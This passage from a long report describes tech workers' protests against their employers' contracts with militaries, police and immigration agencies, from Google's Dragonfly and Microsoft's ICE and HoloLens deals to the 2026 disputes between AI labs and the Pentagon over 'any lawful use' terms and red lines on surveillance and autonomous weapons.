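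Poulson had more reason than most to worry about secrecy because he worked on the accuracy of international searches, which Google could have used in Dragonfly without telling him. He raised objections with his managers and then resigned at the end of August, citing the human rights clause of the AI Principles. Some colleagues urged him to wait, since management might still change its mind. He told The Intercept (2018) that he was more likely to influence Google's decision if he left before the company made it. He was one of only about five employees to resign over Dragonfly by then, and the lack of solidarity surprised him.

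On his second-to-last evening at Google, Poulson met Jeff Dean, the head of AI research. Dean argued that Google would censor only a small share of searches, and compared Chinese surveillance to the secret warrants that American courts issue in foreign intelligence cases. In October, Pichai similarly said that Google could answer well over 99% of searches. Some colleagues wrote their own letter in support of Dragonfly. 9to5Google's *Some Googlers support Dragonfly in opposing letter calling to continue project* reports their argument that the project fitted Google's mission to make information universally accessible, because China had more internet users than any other country. This argument is a serious answer to the objection about censorship, since people may still learn a good deal from a filtered search engine. It does not address the phone numbers, which could have helped the authorities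 identify anyone who searched for a forbidden subject.

Poulson's departure had influence because he made it public. In September he sent his objections to the Senate Commerce Committee, whose members then questioned Google's privacy chief about Dragonfly. A few weeks later, Vice President Mike Pence demanded an end to the project in a speech about Chinese censorship and privacy. But the Trump administration had its own quarrels with China, so Poulson deserves only a little of the credit for Pence's demand.

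On 27 November a group of employees demanded that Google cancel the project outright, this time in a public letter under their own names. The Intercept (2018) reported that Amnesty International held protests in eight cities the same day. The letter had 407 signatures by the next day.

The work stopped, however, because of a dispute about data. Google owned 265.com, a Chinese web directory with a search box that sent users to Baidu, the country's leading search engine. Dragonfly's engineers had been using searches typed there to work out which results Chinese censors would block. Google's privacy staff should have reviewed this, but they learned of it only from the press. The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018) describes how the privacy staff confronted the executives in charge, after which Google barred the engineers from using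 the data. The engineers had to use searches by Chinese speakers in other countries instead, which were a poor substitute. Google moved several groups of engineers to other projects.

Unlike the petitioners, the privacy team had a formal right to review the work, but it could use that right only because somebody had leaked the project to a reporter. Two people familiar with Dragonfly told The Intercept that the leaks and the backlash, from inside and outside the company, had also forced executives to shelve it. The leaks were clearly essential, but it is hard to say how much the two staff letters added, because Congress and human rights groups were pressing Google too.

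Some employees doubted that Google had stopped work on Dragonfly. In March 2019 they reported about 900 changes to the project's code since December, according to TechSpot (2019). Google called this "wholly inaccurate speculation". Bhatia told the Senate in July that the company had terminated the project. When BuzzFeed News asked whether this ruled out a censored search app in future, a spokesperson said only that Google had no plans for one.

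### The JEDI contract

The Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, was a Pentagon plan to put military data on a single commercial cloud system, at a cost of up to $10 billion. Google withdrew on 8 October 2018, days before bids were due. The Spokesman-Review's *Google bows out of Pentagon's $10 billion cloud-computing race* quotes the company's two reasons: it could not be sure the work would comply with its AI Principles, and parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have.

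The second reason might have been enough by itself. Google had provisional approval to handle government data at a "moderate" level of security, while Amazon and Microsoft had higher clearances. NDTV reported that many people at the Pentagon and in the industry expected Amazon to win. Google also objected that the Pentagon wanted a single supplier. According to Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract*, Google said it would have bid for parts of the contract if several companies could share it. This suggests that the principles did not rule out JEDI as a whole. Google was not trying to distance itself from the military either. Pichai had secretly visited the Pentagon in late September to improve relations, according to Data Center Dynamics.

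Staff pressure had an indirect effect at most. The protest over Maven helped to produce the principles, which gave Google a respectable reason to leave a contest it would probably have lost. If Google had been the favourite, its decision would have been a much better test of whether the principles could cost it money.

### How staff organised, and the walkout

Google's communication tools made these campaigns unusually easy to run. The company had tens of thousands of internal mailing lists and message boards, on subjects from engineering to cats, and employees had long questioned executives at weekly meetings. The Maven organisers kept an announcement list for everyone who had signed the letter. Other groups worked largely independently. One tracked resignations, and another submitted Maven questions for every meeting and asked colleagues to vote them up. A third made memes, which management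 began to count as a measure of discontent. Site reliability engineers, who keep Google's most important services running, led much of the organising, according to Kowitt. The company expects them to look for weaknesses and challenge bad decisions.

Some organisers had also learned to use the press. In October 2017 Liz Fong-Jones, one of these engineers, and several colleagues sought advice from Coworker.org, a group that usually helps low-paid workers. Other employees had leaked their comments on diversity to right-wing websites, and harassment and threats followed. Fong-Jones and her colleagues spoke to *Wired* about it in January 2018. She approved of talking publicly about working conditions but opposed leaks about products, because they gave management a reason to tell staff less. Many colleagues agreed with her on leaks. During a meeting about Dragonfly in August 2018, someone passed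 the executives' remarks to a *New York Times* reporter, who posted them while the executives were still speaking. An employee swore at the unknown leaker, and others applauded.

The largest protest was about sexual harassment. In late October 2018 the *New York Times* reported that Google had given Andy Rubin, a former executive, a $90 million exit package despite an accusation of sexual misconduct that the company considered credible. Rubin said the article contained many inaccuracies. On 1 November, about 20,000 people in 50 cities walked out. Under the definition used here, the walkout was mainly a labour dispute, but it drew on the same networks and some of the same organisers as the earlier campaigns. According to Gizmodo, the employees who signed the November letter against Dragonfly listed Maven, Dragonfly and "Google's support for abusers" as reasons they no longer trusted the company.

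The organisers wanted changes to Google's policies on harassment, equity and transparency. They also demanded a workers' representative on the board and an end to forced arbitration, which made employees settle disputes with the company in private instead of in court. Pichai expressed support before the walkout, and Ruth Porat, the chief financial officer, joined it with her team. Some organisers resented this and asked why Porat did not use her position to grant their demands. In February 2019 Google announced that it would end forced arbitration for current and future employees. Kowitt counts this as the only demand Google met, although the company also changed its procedures for reporting harassment. Google refused the board seat. Fong-Jones called this her biggest disappointment, and she resigned soon afterwards.

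At least four times as many people joined the walkout as signed the Maven letter, so Google's concessions did not depend on numbers alone. Dropping Maven cost Google one small contract and some future business, whereas a board seat would have given staff a lasting share of control. Employees quickly won another narrow demand in April 2019, when Google disbanded a new AI ethics council after they objected to the appointment of the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

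Management maintained that the activists were a small, vocal group who did not speak for the workforce. Only a small share of employees signed the petitions against Maven and Dragonfly, but discontent was wider than the signatures suggest. In Google's annual staff survey, 74% of respondents had confidence in Pichai and his team, down 18 percentage points from a year before.

Leaks and petitions were also the most common tactics in a larger sample. In *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it!*, Abdalla (2025) found 153 actions by Google and Microsoft workers in American newspapers. Leaks made up 22% of these, and petitions and similar internal protests made up another 22%. Newspapers learn of leaks more often than of quiet complaints, so the true share of leaks is probably lower. Google's managers had seen how much both tactics depended on the company's openness, and after Dragonfly they closed off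 documents about the project and stopped remote staff from watching company meetings on their own computers. Google later shut many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and a source told Fortune (2026) that organising there is harder as a result.

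## Protest against a customer: police, immigration agencies and armies

The Maven protesters wanted Google to stop one project for the Pentagon. Staff who object to a customer are often asking for more. The customer may be buying the same cloud storage or face-recognition service as thousands of others, so the company has no separate project to cancel and can satisfy its staff only by refusing to sell to that customer. The customer is usually a government agency to which the company hopes to sell other things as well.

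Suppliers also know less about how customers use a standard product. In a blog post on face recognition, Microsoft (2018) said that a company can control a complete service or its own consultants' work fairly closely, but has much less control over customers who build their own systems on its general infrastructure. Managers can therefore say, often sincerely, that they know of no harmful use, and staff can seldom prove them wrong. In June 2018 more than 650 employees of Salesforce, a business software company, asked it to reconsider a contract with US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), whose officers were separating migrant families. Fortune (2018) reported that the chief executive, Marc Benioff, called the separations immoral but refused because Salesforce's software played no part in them.

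Some suppliers have agreed by contract not to refuse service. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that Google and Amazon's Nimbus contract with Israel bars them from denying services to particular government bodies. Even where a company is free to refuse, its managers may believe that it should not overrule an elected government.

### Amazon and face recognition for the police

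Rekognition is an Amazon cloud service that police could use to identify suspects from photos of their faces. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) revealed in May 2018 that Amazon was selling Rekognition to police forces, and organised the campaign that followed. On 18 June the ACLU delivered more than 150,000 petition signatures to Amazon, along with a letter from nearly 70 organisations and another from shareholders, according to its *Letter from Shareholders to Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos regarding Rekognition* (2018).

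Three days later, more than 100 Amazon employees, including senior engineers, asked Jeff Bezos to stop selling face recognition to law enforcement, Business Insider reported. They also wanted Amazon to stop doing business with Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The second demand was more ambitious, since Palantir was only a supplier to ICE, the agency they objected to.

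Amazon did not change its policy. In July Teresa Carlson, who ran its public-sector cloud business, said that the company "unwaveringly" supported American law enforcement, defence and intelligence agencies. A later letter from 450 employees did not change the policy either. Fox News reported Carlson's remark in its coverage of that letter.

On 10 June 2020, two years after the first letter, Amazon banned police from using Rekognition for a year. The company said it hoped Congress would use the time to pass rules. *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* (Pisani, 2020) noted that Amazon did not explain the timing. A Minneapolis police officer had murdered George Floyd on 25 May, and protests against racism and police violence had spread across the country. In May 2021 Amazon extended the ban indefinitely, according to the ACLU of Washington (2021). The ban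 covered only face recognition, so the staff's demand about Palantir went unmet.

The protests over Floyd's murder best explain the timing of Amazon's announcement. Two days earlier, IBM had said it would stop offering general-purpose face recognition, and a day after Amazon's announcement, Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until there was a national law governing it. Staff pressure inside Amazon could hardly have moved all three companies in the same week.

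But the protests would have had less effect on face recognition if outsiders hadn't already made a case against it. According to *Amazon Suspends Police Use of Its Facial Recognition Software for One Year*, researchers had found that Rekognition performed poorly at identifying the gender of people with darker skin, a finding that Amazon disputed. Civil-rights groups had warned that such errors would lead to wrongful arrests if police with a history of discrimination used the software. Amazon's shareholders had voted on proposals about Rekognition two weeks before the ban. In a statement quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*, the campaign group Access Now gave credit to civil-society groups, investors and "other advocates" but did not mention employees.

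The staff letters probably contributed a little. The ACLU welcomed the first letter as support for a campaign already under way, and the letter let campaigners say that even some of Amazon's senior engineers agreed with them. There is no sign that it influenced Amazon's management in the two years before Floyd's murder.

### Microsoft and immigration enforcement

Microsoft's staff learned of the company's work for ICE from a post on its own blog. The post, published in January 2018, said Microsoft was "proud" to provide the agency with cloud services that could help it process data and speed up face recognition. Social media users found the post in June, at the height of public anger over family separations, according to The Verge Today.

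On 19 June more than 100 Microsoft employees published an open letter to the chief executive, Satya Nadella. They asked him to cancel the company's $19.4 million contract with ICE and to adopt a policy against working with clients who violate international human rights law (Gizmodo, *Microsoft Employees Pressure Leadership to Cancel ICE Contract*). The letter soon had over 300 signatures, and the petition that reached Nadella in July had about 500.

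GeekWire (2018) reported that Nadella called the separations "cruel and abusive" and said Microsoft's technology was not contributing to them. He kept the contract. His answer was about how the technology was used, but the signers did not want to serve the agency at all while it acted this way.

Microsoft staff protested again in October 2019, this time over an ICE contract with GitHub, the code-hosting company Microsoft had bought the year before. They argued in a letter that the contract made everyone at Microsoft complicit in the detention of tens of thousands of immigrants. Fortune (2019) reported that the organisers stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. ICE was still a Microsoft customer in 2026.

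Yet Microsoft has refused other public agencies. It wrote in July 2018 that it had turned down some requests for face recognition because of the risk to human rights. The Star's *Microsoft turned down facial-recognition sales on human rights concerns* (2019) describes a California law enforcement agency that wanted the technology in officers' cars and body cameras. Because Microsoft had trained the system mostly on pictures of white men, it concluded that officers would stop and question innocent women and minorities disproportionately often. Microsoft could judge this use in advance because the agency had specified it, which was not possible with an agency that rented general cloud services.

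### HoloLens headsets for the US Army

Microsoft designed HoloLens, a headset that overlays digital images on the wearer's view, for commercial customers. In November 2018 the company won a $479 million US Army contract to develop a version for soldiers, called the Integrated Visual Augmentation System. The Army wanted one device for fighting, rehearsing and training, and its stated aims included "increased lethality".

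In February 2019 a group of employees demanded that Microsoft cancel the contract. In a letter printed in BuzzFeed News' *Microsoft Employees Are Demanding The Company Cancel Its HoloLens Contract*, they wrote that they "did not sign up to develop weapons" and wanted a say in how the company used their work. The organisers soon counted more than 250 signatures, according to Task & Purpose's *‘We do not want to become war profiteers’*.

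The signers objected to the project as well as the customer. They acknowledged that Microsoft had licensed technology to the military before, but they thought it had now crossed into developing weapons, because the Army's version of the headset was designed to help people kill. They also expected the headset to make war resemble a video game and distance soldiers from the bloodshed. Microsoft had claimed not to know how ICE used its technology, but it could not claim that here because the contract described how the Army would use the headset.

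Microsoft kept the contract, and Nadella told CNN that "we're not going to withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies". Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Responds to HoloLens Military Training Concerns* (2019) adds that he thought being a responsible corporate citizen in a democracy mattered, not what 100 people wanted.

### No Azure for Apartheid

Microsoft workers have protested against the company's contracts with the Israeli military since the war in Gaza began in October 2023, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft workers protest supplying of AI technology & cloud services*. Their campaign, No Azure for Apartheid, is named after Microsoft's cloud platform and includes current and former employees.

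The campaign used more disruptive methods than petitions, and Microsoft fired employees who took part. In April 2025 it fired Ibtihal Aboussad, a software engineer who had interrupted a speech at the company's 50th-anniversary celebration. That August protesters camped at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington, and some of them later staged a sit-in in the office of Brad Smith, the company's president. Microsoft fired four employees within days, citing serious breaches of its policies.

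The campaign's main dispute with management was about what Microsoft knew. In May, Microsoft (2025) responded to concerns from employees and the public by saying that an internal review and an outside firm's inquiry, which included interviews with dozens of employees, had found no evidence that the military had used its cloud or AI technology to harm people in Gaza. It confirmed that it supplied Israel's defence ministry with software, cloud services and AI, including translation. It had also given the government limited emergency help to rescue hostages after the attack of 7 October 2023, approving some requests and refusing others.

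In the same statement, Microsoft conceded that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. Hossam Nasr, an organiser whom Microsoft had fired in 2024 after a vigil for Palestinians, said in eWeek's *Was Microsoft Tech Used to Harm People in Gaza?* that the company was contradicting itself by denying that its technology was harming people while admitting that it did not know how the customer used it. Microsoft had claimed only that it found no evidence of harm, but staff had little reason to feel reassured because its review could not examine the places where harm was most likely.

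On 6 August 2025 *The Guardian*, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call reported that Israel's military intelligence agency Unit 8200 was using Microsoft's Azure to store intercepted phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank on a vast scale. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. Nine days after the report, the company opened a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling.

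On 25 September Smith told staff that Microsoft had cut off certain cloud storage and AI services to a unit of the defence ministry. In the email, published as *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, he said that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. The reviewers had worked from Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents and messages. They had not looked at the customer's data, because doing so would have broken Microsoft's privacy commitments.

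Microsoft found relevant evidence in its own records less than two months after somebody made a specific allegation, which weakens the excuse that a supplier can see little of what its customers do. However, Smith said that *The Guardian* had sources outside Microsoft with information that the company could not get.

The newspaper investigation was the decisive cause. Microsoft had heard its employees' concerns when it cleared itself in May, and it reversed that finding only after the August report. The second review started before the sit-in, so the sit-in cannot have prompted it. The staff campaign still mattered, because nearly two years of protest had made the contracts a continuing problem for management before the report appeared. Smith opened his explanation of the decision by acknowledging that many employees cared about the subject.

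Microsoft kept its other contracts with Israel's defence ministry and continued to protect the country's computer networks. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and other groups asked Microsoft to suspend any business that contributed to grave abuses by the Israeli military or other government bodies (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Unit 8200 had reportedly moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the August report. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes intelligence sources who said that the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

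### The letters of 2026 against immigration enforcement

In January 2026, federal immigration officers shot and killed two American citizens, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, in Minneapolis. Technology workers responded with the widest protest yet against a single group of customers.

Employees of several companies signed the first letter, which was organised under the name ICEout.tech. They asked chief executives to cancel contracts with ICE, condemn its violence publicly and telephone the White House to demand that ICE leave American cities. Technology leaders had reportedly talked President Trump out of sending the National Guard to San Francisco the previous October, which gave the signers a precedent for the last request. TechRepublic's *Hundreds of Tech Workers to CEOs* counted more than 450 signatures, from staff at Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and elsewhere. By 6 February there were more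 than 1,700, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Employees Call on Company to End ICE, CBP Contracts* (2026).

Google's staff also had their own petition, organised by the campaign No Tech for Apartheid. It had more than 900 signatures on 6 February and over 1,300 a week later, some of them from contractors, according to WBLS's *Google Workers Sign Letter Opposing Company’s Partnership With ICE, DHS*. The signers did not know exactly what Google was selling to the immigration agencies, so they asked it first to disclose this work and then to end it. Google declined to comment to Bloomberg. It had said earlier that some of its work for the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees both ICE and CBP, was basic cloud infrastructure available to many customers, according to HRD's *More than 1,000 Google workers raise alarm over company’s links to ICE*.

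At Salesforce more than 1,400 employees signed a letter to Benioff, over twice as many as in 2018. Press reports had revealed that the company was pitching AI to ICE to help it hire 10,000 agents quickly and vet tips from the public. Benioff then joked to foreign employees at a company event that ICE agents were in the building monitoring them, according to HR Brew's *Salesforce employees respond to CEO Marc Benioff’s insensitive ICE comment* (2026). These signers had a better chance of success than most, because a company can withdraw a sales pitch more easily than it can break a contract. They also knew what the AI was for, so Benioff could not repeat that his software was not involved. Salesforce had given no substantive public answer when Particle News summarised the dispute.

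Leaked files showed that ICE, a longtime Microsoft customer, had more than tripled the data it kept on Azure in the six months to January 2026 and had used Microsoft's AI tools to search and analyse it. The files did not specify what kind of data it was, according to CE Report's *Microsoft employees voice ethical concerns over ICE contracts*. The group No Azure for Apartheid picketed Microsoft's headquarters and demanded that the company stop working with ICE. Microsoft replied that it supplied ICE with productivity and collaboration tools and did not "think" the agency was using them for mass surveillance of civilians, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft says it does not 'think' US ICE uses firm's tech* (2026). Microsoft had reason to be cautious, because it had been able to see little of how its technology was used in Israel.

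None of these American companies is known to have cancelled an ICE contract in response. The French firm Capgemini announced that it would sell its American subsidiary, which had a contract with ICE, but Semafor's *Corporate leaders face employee pushback over ICE ties* (2026) describes the decision as part of a wider backlash against companies tied to the agency. By October, Google, Meta and others were resisting ICE's broad demands for their users' data. Hindustan Times' *Tech Giants Ramp Up Resistance to ICE* (2026) attributes this to the companies' wish to avoid scrutiny by Democrats. This resistance did not meet the staff's demands, since a company can refuse to hand over users' data and still sell the agency cloud services.

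### Should a company refuse an elected government?

Nadella's reply to the HoloLens protesters was a short version of a case that the company had made four months earlier, in Microsoft's *Technology and the US military* (2018). It has five premises:

1. Everyone who lives in the United States depends on its defence, so the people who provide it should have the best technology available.
2. Civilian authorities control the military through the executive, Congress and the courts.
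3. New weapons raise serious ethical questions, but law and public policy have dealt with such questions before and can do so again.
4. A company that withdraws from military work loses some of its chance to influence the rules.
5. Employees who object to a project can ask to move to another one.

Microsoft concluded that it should go on supplying the military and campaign for good laws on the use of AI.

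Objectors can accept that elected officials have authority over the army and still oppose selling to it, because that authority does not oblige any particular company to sell. Smith himself told staff in 2025 that "we decide what products and services to offer to our customers". *Microsoft's Moral Abdication* (Opinio Juris, 2019) called Nadella's reply an abdication of Microsoft's responsibility to consider how others might use or misuse its technology. Many of the people whom armies and immigration agencies act against also cannot vote for the officials in charge. The HoloLens signers, who described themselves as a global coalition, objected to helping "one country's government" become more lethal.

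Microsoft's record on face recognition undermines the third premise. It asked for legislation in 2018 because the existing rules were inadequate, and in 2020 it refused to sell the technology to American police, who also answer to elected governments, until a national law was in place. Microsoft could reply that face recognition had known flaws, whereas long-established law governs how armies use force. That reply may be adequate for a soldier's headset, but it is less convincing for AI systems that raise unsettled legal questions.

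Events in Israel give the fourth premise mixed support. As a supplier, Microsoft had so little insight into Unit 8200's project that it had to learn about it from journalists, but it could cut off the service only because it had been providing it. Under the fifth premise, letting engineers transfer respects their individual consciences, but it does nothing for those who have already finished the work that the company is now selling to an army.

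Microsoft's remaining argument is a reasonable worry about private power. A few hundred employees have no mandate to decide what a democracy's armed forces may buy, and neither do a company's executives. Microsoft also pointed out in 2018 that an agency doing something objectionable today may do something admirable tomorrow. Both points are much stronger objections to boycotting an agency altogether than to refusing a particular use, such as the mass surveillance that Microsoft's terms prohibit for every customer. Alex Turner, who fought Google's Pentagon agreement from inside DeepMind, takes this middle position in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, arguing that a company can work with Western democracies without giving in to every demand from the Trump administration.

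## Conditions on military use: staff at frontier labs since 2024

Turner's middle position is much less demanding than that of the Maven signers, who wanted Google to build no warfare technology. In February 2026 hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI asked their companies to insist on two limits in talks with the Pentagon: no mass surveillance of Americans, and no killing by machines without human oversight. Since Maven, the frontier labs had dropped their general bans on military work, which left staff to argue about the terms.

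### How the labs gave up their bans

In January 2024, OpenAI deleted the ban on "military and warfare" uses of its models from its policy, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). It kept a rule against using the models to develop weapons. In December 2024, it announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons company, to improve defences against drones. The *Washington Post* reported that some employees asked on an internal forum how OpenAI could stop Anduril from using the technology against aircraft with people on board. Executives replied that the work covered only defensive systems. Other employees supported the partnership, and it went ahead.

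In November 2024 Anthropic joined Palantir and Amazon in offering its AI model Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies. No staff protest became public. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Employees who could accept military work within limits therefore had less to object to.

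Staff at Google DeepMind had more reason to feel that their employer was breaking a promise. When Google bought the lab in 2014, it assured DeepMind's founders that the military would not use their technology. In May 2024 nearly 200 employees signed a letter objecting to Google's contracts with military organisations. They cited reports about its cloud work for Israel but said they were not taking a position on any particular conflict. They asked management to investigate whether armies and weapons makers were using DeepMind's models through Google Cloud, to cut off any that were, and to set up a body to prevent such use. *Time* magazine revealed the letter that August. It reported that Lila Ibrahim, the lab's chief operating officer, had told staff that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and had pointed to the terms that cloud customers must accept.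 One signer said staff had received no meaningful response.

The DeepMind signers had relied on the AI Principles that Google adopted after Maven. In February 2025 Google removed the clauses on weapons and surveillance, so protesters could no longer quote them against new contracts. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, argued in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. Employees posted sarcastic memes on an internal message board, the Alphabet Workers Union complained that Google had not consulted its staff, and some DeepMind employees in London later turned to a union.

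In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The Intercept sued for the contract documents and found that, besides selling software, the labs had agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", brief officials on future models, and take part in simulated exercises. The documents became public only in September 2026, so most staff who protested earlier that year probably did not know how much their companies had already promised.

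### The Pentagon demands "any lawful use"

In January 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract within 180 days. He also told it to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, reads the second instruction as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms (*Military AI Policy by Contract*, 2026). The Pentagon does not want to rely on a model that refuses a lawful order because of its developer's safety policy.

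Anthropic was the first company the order affected, because Claude was already running on classified networks. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept the new wording. Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that officials had threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" and to force it to remove its safeguards under the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry. He pointed out that the threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that Claude was essential to it.

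Anthropic's first red line concerned domestic mass surveillance, some of which is legal. American agencies can legally buy people's personal data from commercial brokers. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, told Fortune (2026) that an agency could buy huge amounts of this data and analyse it with AI, which would in effect be mass surveillance. An "any lawful use" clause would therefore permit some of the surveillance Anthropic wanted to rule out.

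The second red line concerned fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons, but he did not reject them in principle.

Anthropic's red lines allowed most military uses. Claude was reportedly used to propose targets in the American war against Iran, as part of a system built by Palantir. On the first day of that war, an American airstrike killed 120 schoolchildren. Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know whether the military had used Claude in the strike, according to The Intercept. In 2018, thousands of Google employees had objected to software that only flagged objects in drone footage. Employees who adopted Anthropic's position in 2026 were defending terms that allowed a model to help choose targets if a person made the final decision.

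### "We Will Not Be Divided"

On the day of Amodei's refusal, more than 100 Google employees who worked on AI wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking that Google adopt the same two red lines for its Gemini models. The Decoder reported that Dean had already expressed support for Anthropic's position.

Employees of Google and OpenAI also signed a joint open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The organisers said they did not belong to any AI company or political group. They verified that signers were employees but let them stay anonymous to the public.

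The letter grew quickly:

- On the evening of 26 February it had more than 160 signatures from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*.
- On 28 February it had 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI, by the count in *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (mr-branding, 2026).
- By 10 March it had nearly 900 in all, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*.

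The signers mainly argued that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the others would give in, and that this could work only while none of them knew where the others stood. A public letter could help, because employees can announce a common position even when their managers do not talk to each other. The commentator thezvi writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that OpenAI believed antitrust law prevented it from consulting Anthropic about terms.

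In a memo to staff that evening, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had long opposed the use of AI for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. He also said he would seek a deal to put OpenAI's models on classified networks, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*. Staff and management therefore disagreed mainly about whether OpenAI should sign anything while the Pentagon was punishing a competitor, and whether a contract that allowed all lawful uses could protect those red lines.

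### OpenAI's deal and the backlash

On 27 February Hegseth announced on social media that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, so the attempt at a common front failed about a day after the open letter appeared.

Many of OpenAI's customers were angry too. Uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by nearly 300%, according to early reports quoted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Claude became the most popular app in Apple's App Store. Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. On 2 March he published new wording that prohibited intentional surveillance of Americans, including through the purchase of commercial data. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence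 agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

Tillipman attributes these changes to the public backlash, including the staff letter and the customer boycott, rather than to any formal legal review. Nobody can fully separate the effects of the letter from those of the boycott. But OpenAI made a real concession, because the new wording addressed the gap Jain had described.

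The amendment did not change the terms on weapons. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work since November 2024, resigned over the agreement. She said that surveillance of Americans without a judge's oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". Her public departure was a "noisy exit" in Kessinger's sense. She objected as much to the rushed decision as to its content, as OpenAI had negotiated the agreement in a few days.

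At a company-wide meeting in early March, Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He said the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's technical advice but did not want its opinion on whether a military action was a good idea.

Within hours of Anthropic filing two lawsuits against the government in March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, submitted a brief supporting it. They argued that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's scientific and industrial competitiveness, an argument that judges and officials could accept without sharing the signers' views on weapons. All of them signed in a personal capacity, so the brief did not commit their employers to anything. This let them publicly help a competitor that had refused to sign with the Pentagon while their own companies were still negotiating with it or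 had just signed.

### Google signs in April

Google's negotiations lasted longer, and its staff had time to object before it signed. Turner spent two months trying to prevent the deal. On 27 April hundreds of employees published a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified military work. They argued that working so closely with AI gave them a responsibility to prevent its most dangerous uses, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026). Press counts that week ranged from more than 560 to about 600 signatures, including those of more than 20 directors and vice-presidents.

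These signers asked for more than the February signers had, since a ban on classified work would exclude many uses that neither red line covers. According to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, they wanted the ban because Google cannot monitor its models on classified networks that are cut off from the internet. Google would have to trust the Pentagon to respect any limits in the contract, so refusing the work is the only limit it could enforce alone.

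Google signed the contract at 4 p.m. on the day the letter appeared, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The letter grew to about 1,000 signatures by early May. The DeepMind researcher who gave Nolan that figure had by then lowered their hopes to a commitment from management to be more open about such contracts. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military and would continue.

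### What the two contracts allow

OpenAI has published extracts from its contract, and The Information, a technology news site, reported the main terms of Google's. Both contracts let the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes, but they differ in the wording of the limits and in who controls the safeguards.

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | The system "shall not be intentionally used" for it | The system "should not be used for" mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
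| Autonomous weapons | The system will not independently direct them where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | The system "should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight |
| Safety filters | OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" | Google must help adjust them at the government's request |

In a contract, "shall not" normally creates a duty, while "should not" only expresses an expectation. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the AI law institute LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to give some guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, and that Google's gave none. Google's sentence is also ambiguous, because its condition about human oversight could apply to surveillance as well as weapons. On that reading, the sentence would not even discourage mass surveillance that a person supervises. Google also has no veto over lawful uses,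 as Turner complained.

OpenAI's wording is firmer but also has gaps. The word "intentionally" matters because American agencies have long said that they collect Americans' communications only incidentally while spying on foreigners. EFF expects them to make the same argument here. Tillipman also warns that the word could nullify the prohibition, since the published extracts do not define "domestic surveillance".

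The clause on weapons applies only where some other rule already requires human control. The main Pentagon rule, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon decides what is appropriate. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI says the contract requires the Pentagon to follow the laws and policies of early 2026, even if they change later. Tillipman replies that outsiders cannot assess this claim without the contract's full text.

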